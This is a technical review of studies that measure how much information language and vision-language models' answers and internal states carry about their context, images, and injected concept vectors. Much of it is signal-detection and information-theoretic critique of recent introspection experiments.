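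A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. To find out how much the answer depends on the input, the experimenter has to vary the input while keeping the question fixed.

### Susceptibility to context

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, do this for text. Their susceptibility score is the mutual information between the context $C$ placed before a question and the model's answer $A$, for a fixed question $q$:

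$$\chi(q) = I(C;A\,|\,Q=q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A|c,q)\,\|\,p(A|q)\big)$$

Here $p(A|q)$ is the model's answer distribution averaged over all the contexts.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Slovenia after reading one of two equally likely contexts. If the context names Ljubljana, the model gives Ljubljana a probability of 95% and Maribor 5%. If it names Maribor, the model gives Ljubljana 51% and Maribor 49%. The average of these two distributions, 73% and 27%, has an entropy of 0.84 bits. The two distributions have an average entropy of 0.64 bits, so the susceptibility is the difference, 0.20 bits. For an invented country, the model might give a probability of 95% to whichever city the context names, and the susceptibility would be 0.71 bits.

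Counting changed answers would miss the influence in the Slovenian case, because Ljubljana remains the most likely answer throughout. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) use the same drop from 95% to 51% in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* to argue for measuring the whole distribution.

The susceptibility score also depends on which contexts the experimenter includes. If every context named Ljubljana, the score would be close to zero even if the model copied its answer from the text. Only contexts that contradict each other, or the answer the model would give without them, can show whether an answer came from the context or from the model itself.

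Du and colleagues applied the score to 122 kinds of fact, each with 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 contexts. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 yes-or-no questions. This supports the idea that learned expectations reduce the influence of context, although the test found no such difference for many kinds of fact.

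Liu and colleagues found that well-known entities were as susceptible as obscure ones. They used an approximation that is 70 times faster than sampling contexts. It treats a context as a small random change to the model's input vectors, equally likely in every direction, so it cannot reflect whether the context mentions the entity. For the same Pythia model, the approximation correlated at only 0.34 with the sampled scores on open questions. The disagreement may therefore come from the approximation, as Liu and colleagues also note.

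### From answers to internal states

Susceptibility measures only outputs, and both papers simplify further by using only the first token of the answer. The internal state can carry information about a context that doesn't affect the answer.

Replacing the answer $A$ with the state in the formula would not help, because for a network without internal randomness the score would usually equal the entropy of the contexts. A more useful test measures how well a probe of limited capacity can recover one part of the context, here the city it names. The experimenter chooses that city at random, regardless of the truth, and varies the wording around it. The probe then predicts the city from the state, and its loss on new trials gives a lower bound on the information the state carries about the city. Learned expectations cannot inflate this bound, because the question and the weights are the same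 on every trial. If the bound is high but the answer carries little information about the named city, the state encodes the context's claim but the answer does not follow it.

### Layers with and without an image

With images, researchers more often compare a model's responses with and without the picture. Ye, Li and colleagues (*Not All Tokens See Equally*, 2026) did this for each token that Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions. Most tokens hardly depended on the image. In captions, words for objects that were in the picture depended on it more than words for hallucinated objects did.

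This score resembles susceptibility but uses a different reference, the prediction $p_0$ without any image, instead of the average over images. For a fixed question and images $V$, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_V\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(A|V,q)\,\|\,p_0(A|q))\big] = I(V;A\,|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A|q)\,\|\,p_0(A|q)\big)$$

The last term measures the effect of having any image. A model that answers "yes" to every picture and "there is no image" when given none would get a high score, even though its answers carry no information about what the picture shows.

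Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, ran each question with and without its image and measured the cosine distance between the last token's two internal states at every layer. They then grouped the questions by whether removing the image changed the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two groups had similar distances in the early layers and began to differ at around layers 18 to 20. All ten models tested showed such a transition, across six datasets.

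The grouping makes this result partly circular, because two runs that end in different answers must have different states near the output. Some separation in the last layers is therefore guaranteed, and the depth at which it starts is the informative part. On a test that requires visual reasoning, Long and colleagues also averaged the distances on each side of the transition and correlated each average with whether the answer was correct. In Qwen, the correlation was 0.72 after the transition and 0.15 before it. In Gemma-3-4B, it was already 0.47 before the transition, so the division between early and late layers is less clear.

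The distance between two states does not measure how much information they carry about the input. If adding any image moves the state by the same large vector, the state carries no information about which image the model received. If each image instead moves the state by a tiny but distinct amount, and nothing else varies, someone reading the state could identify the image without error.

The information carried by a difference between states depends on its size relative to the other variation in the state. If the states with and without an image are normally distributed around points a distance $d$ apart, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is $d^2/(2\sigma^2\ln 2)$ bits. A distance of 1 then gives 0.72 bits for $\sigma = 1$ and 72 bits for $\sigma = 0.1$. Long and colleagues prove a link between distance and this divergence,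 but only for squared Euclidean distance and assuming a standard deviation of 1. Even a correct divergence would compare having an image with having none. To measure information about the image's content, the experimenter has to present many images with the same question and read the differences between them from the state.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal states, recorded while it has an image, can show that its answer doesn't depend on that image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They then paired different wordings of the same question about the same image whose responses had opposite labels. Linear probes on the residual streams of two models distinguished the labels with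 57–75% accuracy, depending on the model and benchmark.

The labels are only a proxy, as Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge. A model can give the same answer with and without the image because the image confirmed the expected answer. Since the image is the same within a pair, the label may also depend mostly on whether the wording makes the model detect that a picture is missing. If so, the probe may have detected a property of the wording. A simple word-frequency classifier on the responses did worse than their best probes, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

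### Dividing the information between image and text

Partial information decomposition divides what image and text contribute to an answer. For a visual source $V$, a linguistic source $L$ and a target $Y$,

$$I(V,L;Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is the information that both sources share, $U_V$ is the information that only the visual source provides, $U_L$ is the information that only the linguistic source provides, and $S$ is the information available only from both together. The visual source alone provides $R + U_V$, the linguistic source alone provides $R + U_L$, and the two together provide $R + U_V + U_L + S$. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so the result depends on an additional definition of what counts as shared.

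Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, applied this to every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using six types of question about photographs. At each layer, they averaged the states at the image tokens to get $V$ and those at the question tokens to get $L$. The target was the model's logit for the correct answer. They compressed the states, made them roughly normally distributed, and calculated the four parts with a formula for normal variables.

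| Part | Last layer, average of six tasks |
|---|---|
| Linguistic only | 18.1 bits |
| Shared | 1.6 bits |
| Visual only | 1.4 bits |
| Joint | 1.3 bits |

The linguistic part made up about 82% of the total, ranging from 48% for choosing an object's category to 97% for naming an attribute. The visual part was highest in the first two layers and then declined, while the linguistic part rose steeply from about layer 19. The joint part is below 2% according to the paper's abstract, but about 6% according to the values in the table. Wu and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers literally. A total of 22 bits far exceeds what a choice between a few answers could carry, and is possible only because a logit is a continuous number.

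"Linguistic" here means only that the information is at the question's positions, though it may have come from the image. Suppose a ball is randomly red or blue, and the question randomly asks either whether it is red or whether it is blue. Neither the image nor the question alone gives any information about the yes-or-no answer, but together they determine it, so the full bit is joint. Once attention has brought the colour to the question's positions and the network has computed the answer there, the states at those positions contain the whole bit. The decomposition then counts the bit as linguistic, although it depends equally on the image and the question.

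To test whether visual information takes this route, Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question tokens to the image tokens in LLaVA-1.6-7B. For questions about spatial relations, the visual part rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, as they had predicted. But the linguistic part also rose, from 21.5 to 23.1 bits, although blocking its supposed source should have reduced it. They interpret this as compensation. Another possible reason is that the target is the model's own logit, so when the model has to guess from the question, its question states still predict the guess.

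Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, got a seemingly opposite result with 26 models. The joint part was large, especially on two of four multiple-choice tests, and the visual part was small throughout. They used the image and text embeddings at the network's input as sources, and the model's distribution over the answer options as the target. At the input, no information has yet passed between image and text, so most visual questions should resemble the example of the ball. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither gives a share of "vision" that holds for all definitions.

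Xiu and colleagues also compared their estimates with how much accuracy fell when they removed the image. Across models, the correlation between this drop and the joint part was 0.81 and 0.74 on the two tests where the joint part was large, and 0.46 and 0.40 on the others. This is good evidence that the joint part reflects reliance on the image. However, they estimated what each source provides alone by replacing the other with noise, and a model may respond differently to noise than to a missing input.

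### Words supplied and words generated

Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for a person's ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a word-pair test of this ability for six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials the model received two words and had to copy the second. In others it received only the first word and had to produce the second itself. The model then had to judge whether the second word was external or internal.

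In the first experiment, the models made the judgment either within the same response or a few turns later. Every model correctly identified all of its own words, but accuracy on supplied words ranged from 48% to 100%.

This ceiling prevents any separation of sensitivity from bias. If calling a generated word internal counts as a hit, the hit rate is 100% for every model, and its $z$ value is infinite without a correction. With 144 trials of each kind, the log-linear correction would set it to 2.70 for all models, which gives

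$$d' = 2.70 - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(2.70 + z(F)\big)$$

Both $d'$ and $c$ now depend only on the false-alarm rate $F$. Gemma 3 12B labeled 52% of the supplied words as its own when it judged them in a later turn, so its $d'$ would be 2.65 and its $c$ −1.38. The high $d'$ reflects the fixed hit rate. The false alarms could come from poor evidence or from a bias toward answering "internal". Recording graded evidence, such as the logit difference between the two answers, might have avoided the problem.

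Some errors also occurred before the model judged the word's source. When Gemma 3 12B did the whole task in one response, it failed to copy the supplied word in 63% of trials. If it wrote a word of its own, "internal" was arguably the right answer. Whenever it copied the word correctly, it also named the right source.

In the second experiment, the models processed 10 or 20 pairs before judging the source of any word. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of supplied words but only 38% of their own. Most of this difference came from a bias toward answering "external", since $d'$ was near zero for most models. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, with a $d'$ of 2.0 for 10 pairs and 1.6 for 20. Feedback after each answer raised its $d'$ for 10 pairs to 2.3 but lowered Gemma 3 12B's to −0.95, which means that Gemma answered "external" more often for its own words than for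 supplied ones.

The conversation still contained every pair, so a model could in principle have passed this test by checking who wrote the word first, without any internal trace of having generated it. Ranjan and colleagues did not record internal states, so the experiments also don't show whether the models that failed had information about the source that they didn't use in their answers.

### Seen or injected

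Concept injection gives a model internal content that appears nowhere in the conversation by adding a vector for a concept to its activations. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, combined this with images. They chose the image and the injected concept independently, then asked the model to name the main object it saw, to say whether someone had injected a thought, and to name that thought. An answer counted as correct only if the model reported the injection, named the concept and did not also list the concept as something it saw.

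The tests covered six models and up to 150 concepts. Only Gemma-3-27B named injected concepts clearly more often when asked about thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind (31% against 3%). These percentages count only exact matches, while the table uses a slightly more lenient match. The main injection was at layer 37 of 62, at the positions where the model writes its answer.

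| Picture | Notices an injection | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 44.7% | 34.7% |
| Generated image of another object | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Plain grey, 36 concepts | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Photograph of another object, same 36 concepts | 12.0% | 1.9% |

The model reported an injection in 3 of 972 trials without one, and random vectors of the same strength never produced a report. A visible object nearly eliminated the model's correct reports, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B correct reports rose from 7% to 16% when an object was visible.

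The drop in detection from 44.7% to 15.3% could come from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. If $d'$ had stayed at about 2.6, its value on the grey image, and only the criterion had changed, the false-alarm rate would have fallen from 0.3% to about 0.014%. That change is far too small to detect with this number of trials. Rare false alarms cause much the same difficulty here as perfect hit rates did in the word-pair test.

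Even on the grey image, the model listed the injected concept as seen in 23% of trials, and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. When the prompt omitted the sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image, correct reports fell to 10% and false reports of seeing the concept rose to 65%. When the prompt asked about the injection before the picture, the model never reported an injection. The concept was still available, since adding a second vector at layer 45 that pushed the model towards answering "yes" raised correct reports under this prompt to 39%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under the standard prompt, the same vector mostly produced false alarms.

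Where the vector was injected also affected which source the model reported. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues derived a concept's vector from images and added it at the image tokens in layer 21, Gemma reported seeing the object in 47% of trials and never reported an injection. With the same kind of injection, 87% of its captions for real photographs mentioned an object that was not there.

To find out when a visible object interferes with reports of an injected concept, the researchers replaced the states at all 256 image tokens with those from a grey image, from a chosen layer onward. The text positions could then read the real image only in the layers before the replacement. Replacing the states from layer 5 or 15 restored correct reports to about 33%, almost the level for a grey image. Replacing them from layer 25 or later left correct reports at 0.7–2.7%, and in 69–77% of trials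 the model now listed the injected concept as something it had seen.

The interfering information must therefore reach the text positions between layers 15 and 25. After that, removing the object from the image positions no longer helps. The text positions may retain the information that something is there to see, while the injection supplies its identity, but the researchers did not measure this directly.

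Long and colleagues found their transition at about 60% of the network's depth in three sizes of Gemma 3, including the 27B model, where it would be near layer 37. The two studies used different prompts, but their results are consistent if information from the image reaches the text positions well before it separates the questions whose answers depend on the image from the other questions. A layer where the distances for the two groups are still similar may therefore already contain the image's content.

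## A full test: concepts injected into language models

In a concept-injection experiment, the experimenter can keep the text the same and choose at random whether to add a vector to a language model's activations, which concept the vector represents and at which words to add it. Someone who saw only the text could only guess at these choices. If the model's answers depend on the vector, the information must have come from its internal states. The answers may carry information about whether a vector was added, which concept it represents or where it was added, and each of these needs its own test.

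### Lindsey's experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared online in 2025. Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey injected the vector into a single layer from just before the question until the end of the answer.

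With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and then named the right concept in about 20% of trials. That rate is for the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, Lindsey found no false alarms in the ordinary production models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the rates were exactly 20% and 0%, and half of the trials had an injection, an answer would carry 0.11 bits of information about whether there was an injection. This figure probably understates how well the model detects injections, because trials in which it noticed one but named the wrong word counted as failures.

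Several controls addressed simpler explanations. Injecting the same vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The injection might also have pushed the model to mention the concept, and claiming to detect a thought might have been the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%. The model detected no random vectors until they were about as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then it detected them in 9 of 100 trials.

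In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and asked, without mentioning injections, whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for that word to the activations before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 more often accepted it as intended. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect, so the answer depended on the model's state before the word, and not just on the vector making the concept seem familiar.

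### Injecting into cached states

A vector that stays active while the model answers can push the concept's name directly into the answer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided this by removing the vector before asking the question. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and fixed the whole conversation in advance:

1. Add a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model processes the first message and a preset reply, and cache the resulting keys and values.
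2. Remove the vector.
3. Let the model process a second message, which asks whether it detects an injected thought, and the preset words "The answer is".
4. Record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

The experimenters wrote the model's words, so it cannot infer the injection from them. It also processes the question with normal activations, so information about the injection can reach the answer only through the cache.

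The researchers tested nine concepts with 24 prompts, each combining one of four descriptions of the procedure with one of six background options. They described the procedure accurately in one version, wrongly claimed to have fine-tuned the weights in another, only asked whether some concept seemed salient in a third, and wrote the fourth poetically. The background options included no text, meaningless filler, a piece about gardening, and an explanation of how cached states could allow a model to introspect.

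With the accurate description alone, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding the explanation raised these figures to 0.8% and 39.9%. If we treat them as a false-alarm rate and a hit rate, $z(0.399) = -0.26$ and $z(0.008) = -2.41$, so

$$d' = -0.26 + 2.41 = 2.15, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.26 + 2.41) = 1.33$$

If half of the trials have an injection, the model says yes in 20.4% of all trials. The entropy of its answers is then 0.729 bits, which falls to 0.519 bits once we know whether there was an injection. An answer therefore carries 0.21 bits of information about whether there was an injection. The table compares this prompt with two others.

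| Model and prompt | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without | $d'$ | $c$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, accurate description | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 | 0.00 bits |
| Qwen 32B, description and explanation | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 | 0.21 bits |
| Llama 3.3 70B, description and explanation | 73% | 97% | −1.27 | −1.24 | 0.09 bits |

The 73% is calculated from the reported false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy. In Qwen, the explanation lowered the criterion, making the model readier to say yes, and also raised $d'$ from almost nothing to about 2. In Llama, the same explanation made the model say yes nearly every time, and an injection made "yes" less likely.

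### Why average probabilities are not counts

The 39.9% used in these calculations is an average of probabilities, not a count of "yes" answers. The text is the same in every run, so without an injection the model always gives "yes" the same probability. With an injection, the probability varies across 90 runs, one for each combination of nine concepts and ten versions of the vector. The usual two overlapping bell curves therefore don't describe these data, and there is no trial count from which to calculate an error for $d'$.

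The average also doesn't show how the probability is distributed across runs. If every injected run gave "yes" a probability of 39.9%, anyone who could read the probability would detect every injection and gain the full bit, but a model that always picked its most likely token would answer "no" each time and transmit nothing. If the model instead gave "yes" a probability of 100% in 39% of the injected runs and 0.8% in the rest, reading the probability would yield only 0.23 bits. One answer drawn at random from the model's probabilities carries 0.21 bits, and the probabilities themselves carry between 0.23 bits and 1 bit.

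The choice of prompt also affects what a "yes" means. The vague description gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate) of 68% without a background text and 84% with meaningless filler, the highest of the 24 prompts. But injecting the concept of cats makes cats salient, so a report that cats seem salient could be true without the model detecting any interference. The description that wrongly mentioned fine-tuning worked about as well as the accurate one, so the answers probably carry little information about how the researchers changed the model.

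### Which concept was injected

To test for content, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and a tenth option, "no injection", and asked for the number. They shuffled the list five times for each case. They read the answer at layer 62 with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to an earlier layer. They then dropped the "no injection" option, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and entered them in a confusion matrix.

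With the accurate description alone, the matrix contained 0.61 of the possible 3.17 bits about the concept. Adding the explanation raised this to 1.05 bits.

Deleting the tenth option, "no injection", makes these figures conditional on the model choosing one of the concepts. If the model gave "no injection" 99%, the right concept 0.9% and the others 0.1% in total, the rescaled matrix would show 90% for the right concept. The figures therefore measure how well the state separates the concepts, not how often the model would name the right one. This is why the state can carry 0.61 bits about the concept under a prompt where the probability of "yes" hardly changes.

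The model's accuracy varied widely between concepts, so 1.05 bits does not mean that it recognised a third of them equally well. It chose "programming" in 99.7% of the cases where the researchers had injected that concept and "truth" in 95.6%, but it also favoured these two when another concept had been injected. It was right in 39% of cases for "love". For "death" it was right in 6%, less often than it chose "death" overall. Its average accuracy over the nine concepts was 30%, compared with 11% by chance. An accuracy of 30% guarantees only 0.18 bits. Most of the rest of the 1.05 bits comes from the uneven pattern of answers, including the wrong ones.

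The often-quoted figure of 1.66 bits is the highest result from the 24 prompts. It comes from the prompt that combined the poetic description with a text about the history of introspection in psychology. With this prompt, the model identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases, "death" in 89% and "truth" in 86%, but never "cats" or "bread", the only two concrete objects on the list. Results varied little between versions of the vectors, so chance probably did not inflate the maximum much. A more serious limitation is that the figure applies only to one favourable prompt and nine hand-picked concepts.

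The yes-or-no answers were at chance under the prompts that revealed the most about the concept. Across prompts, the paper also reports a correlation of 0.68 between concept information and "detection sensitivity", its term for the probability of "yes" after an injection. This is a hit rate, so a prompt that makes the model say yes to everything raises it without improving detection. The two results can therefore both hold, and the correlation is weak evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism.

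Replications on two larger models gave mixed results:

| Model | Accurate description alone | With the explanation | Highest concept information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% | 1.66 bits |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% | 1.19 bits |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 38% | 0.92 bits |

The percentages are balanced accuracies for detection. Neither larger model showed a significant correlation between concept information and the hit rate. In all three models, the signal was stronger a few layers before the output than at the output. In the 32B model, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Someone who sees only the answers would therefore underestimate how much information the states contain.

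### The objection from shifted logits

An injection could make a model more inclined to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026). They added vectors at the tokens of one sentence and measured how much the logit for "yes" rose relative to the logit for "no". With the strongest injection in the first layer, the difference rose by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when they asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

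Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The average gap between them was −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The gap is more informative than the correlation, which would be just as high if the shift on the detection question were always twice as large as the other. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same pattern in the same model, over the same layers and strengths.

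The logits carried information about the injection. With the strongest injection in the first layer, the logit difference rose above its usual level in 97.3% of trials. But an observer could have detected the injection equally well by asking the model about breathing underwater, so its response to the detection question had no special connection with what the question asked. The model's answer would usually still have been "no", because the logit difference without an injection was −3.96.

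Lindsey's control with unrelated questions does not fully answer this objection for larger models, because it counted the model's answers instead of measuring its logits. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 80 on every question. The probability of "yes" would rise from 0.8% to about 39% on a detection question, but only from 0.001% to 0.08% on a factual question. The model would still answer the factual question correctly, so the control would seem to rule out a general shift toward "yes" that had in fact occurred.

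Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a wider range of controls, which together rule out two simple explanations for an effect of this size. The first is that injection shifts all answers uniformly. That could explain why answers to clear factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the same shift would take an answer from 50% to almost 99%, and answers to debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by at most 8 points. The second explanation is that injection makes the model unsure of everything and so pulls every answer towards 50%. That would explain why answers to debatable questions barely moved, but it should have visibly changed the factual ones. Random noise as strong as the concept vectors also had almost no effect.

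Answers to control questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the detection question did. The controls therefore don't rule out that some of the effect depends on the kind of question and is unrelated to detecting an injection.

An informal replication on 14 open models included two further tests. In the mismatch test, the question named a concept, and the injected vector either matched it or stood for something very different. A model that registered the content should lean more towards "yes" when the two match, but no model showed a significant difference. In the inversion test, the question was whether the trial was a control with no injection, so the right answer after an injection was "no". Results varied between models. Across questions, an injection tended to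 shrink the gap between "yes" and "no", whichever answer the model had favoured. Averaged over all models, answers to the detection question shifted no more than answers to factual questions, though some models deviated strongly from this average in each direction.

A reply to this work pointed out that the injection stayed active while the model answered, so the vector was affecting how the model read the question and chose its answer. The cached-state design prevents this, which is a good reason not to apply the result directly to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment. The reply doesn't answer the criticism of experiments that also leave the vector active, and it doesn't explain why matching vectors did no better than mismatched ones.

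### Locating the injection

A bias towards answering "yes" cannot help a model locate an injection. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a vector at the tokens of one, and asked which sentence it was. They moved the injection through all ten positions while keeping the sentences fixed, so neither the wording nor a bias towards one number could produce a high score. The model was right in up to 88% of trials, compared with 10% by chance. At that accuracy, the formula for accuracies shows that its answers carried at least 2.4 of the possible 3.3 bits about the position.

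The model also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities depended on early injection. The 88% figure was for injection at the third layer, and accuracy in locating a sentence was at or below chance for injections from about a third of the way through the network onward.

The model may use a simple method to find the altered sentence. When the researchers injected a vector into one of five sentences, attention from the last token shifted most strongly to that sentence in all 32 attention heads of the next layer. The model could solve the task by attending to unusual activations and copying the number beside them. Its answer would still carry information about the injection, but would not require a general ability to inspect internal states.

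In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe on the same trials. They used nine sentences and saved versions of OLMo 3 32B from different points in training. They injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector into the first layer. The table adds the minimum information that each accuracy implies, out of 3.17 bits.

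| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% (0.3 bits) | not reported |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% (3.0 bits) | 11.1% (0 bits) |
| Released base model | 99.1% (3.1 bits) | 89.6% (2.4 bits) |

Early in training, the altered sentence could be identified almost perfectly from the model's state, while the model's answers were at chance. Later training mainly taught the model to use information that was already easy to read from its state. Even random weights pass some of this information along, as in the untrained BERT. The model's performance was also fragile, with accuracy in the released version falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when the injection moved from layer 0 to layer 6.

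### Detection without content

A model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. There were no false alarms, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true rate could be as high as 10%.

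When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 75% of cases. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "sea" for "oceans".

Three further results distinguish detecting an injection from naming the concept. When the researchers made the model say the concept's name earlier in the conversation, correct naming improved more than detection. When they stopped the injection before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often after injections in the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came up to 43 words later. The injection seems to have to stay active for a while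 before the model names the right concept.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that a prompt can easily produce false detections. At many layers, the models reported injections into another model as often as injections into themselves. Even at a layer where the rates differed, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of cases and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported an injection into itself more often than either, so a bias towards agreeing with strange suggestions explains only part of the effect.

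They also object to reading the cached-state results as recognition of a concept. Information about the concept clearly persists in the cache, but it may persist as any earlier content does, without the model detecting it as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. But their shuffled list rules out a mere tendency to say the concept's name, because the answer is a number whose meaning changes from trial to trial.

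The detection may not be specific to injections. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without an injection. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. This applies the irrelevant-signal control to introspection, and the result suggests that the answers carry information about unusual states in general.

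### How the answer comes about

Work on mechanisms also separates detecting an injected concept from identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts and found a group of features (patterns of activity extracted by a separately trained network) that promote the answer "no". These gate features are most active when nothing is injected. An injected vector activates many weak features in the next layers, and these suppress the gate features, allowing the model to answer "yes".

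When the researchers reset the gates in an injected run to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In runs where they made the model begin by saying it had detected a thought, the same change reduced how often it named the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. In 23% of tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the vector from one concept to the other triggered detection, and so did its reverse. A single direction that means "yes" could not produce this result, because reversing it should favour "no".

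The detection rate varied widely by concept, from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees". A "yes" alone therefore carries some information about which concept was injected, but not enough to identify it.

The ability to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one appeared only after post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of both kinds of trial, so its answers carried no information about the injection. In a version of OLMo with saved training stages, the ability appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Locating a sentence needed no post-training in Rubin and colleagues' experiments, so the two tasks evidently have different requirements, even if both depend on an unusual state.

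Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The paper treats this as evidence of a hidden introspective capacity. The new rates give a $d'$ of 1.81. If $d'$ had been the same before, a hit rate of 10.8% would imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The whole change could therefore come from a lower criterion for reporting a detection. In that case, the capacity would be real, but removing the direction would have made the model more likely to report a detection without improving the evidence behind it.

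Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, combined detection and location in one task. They added a vector at one of ten tokens, or at none, and the model had to give the token's label or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, three models located 44% to 66% of injections and answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. These rates apply to concepts chosen in advance for high accuracy. They also depend on the labels, since Llama answered "none" in only 13% of such trials when the labels were shuffled digits.

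In each model, 32 attention heads influenced whether it reported a position at all, and one or two later heads helped select the position. When the researchers combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one token with the second group's outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the second group's token. Resetting the first group to its normal outputs suppressed the report, even when the second group still supplied the position. A model can therefore have information about where an injection is and still answer that there was none.

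### A negative result with a positive control

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether their computation had been changed and found that their answers carried almost no information about whether it had. The interventions included setting activations to zero, rescaling them, adding noise and replacing them with values from another run. Ferrara paired each intervention trial with a sham trial that had the same questions but no intervention. Over 11,216 pairs from the two models tested most thoroughly, the AUC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. An equivalence test put the excess over chance below 0.0015, which is stronger evidence of near-chance performance than the lack of a significant difference would be.

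To check that the method could detect a model that reports such changes, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report them. The copy correctly classified all 100 interventions and all 100 sham trials, on directions absent from its training, for a $d'$ of 5.15. That value was calculated after adjusting the perfect hit and false-alarm rates to 99.5% and 0.5%, so it is not a precise measurement of sensitivity. The result shows that the scoring works, but it cannot show that an untrained model understood the question in the way the trained one did.

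Linear probes detected the interventions from the internal states of the two models that Ferrara probed. Their accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% imply that the states carried at least 0.75 and 0.19 bits of information about the interventions. One of these models, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, so the AUC of its answers is 0.5 regardless of what evidence it has. Its stated confidence was lower after an intervention and separated the two kinds of trial with an AUC of 0.647. The negative result for this model therefore partly reflects its criterion for reporting an intervention.

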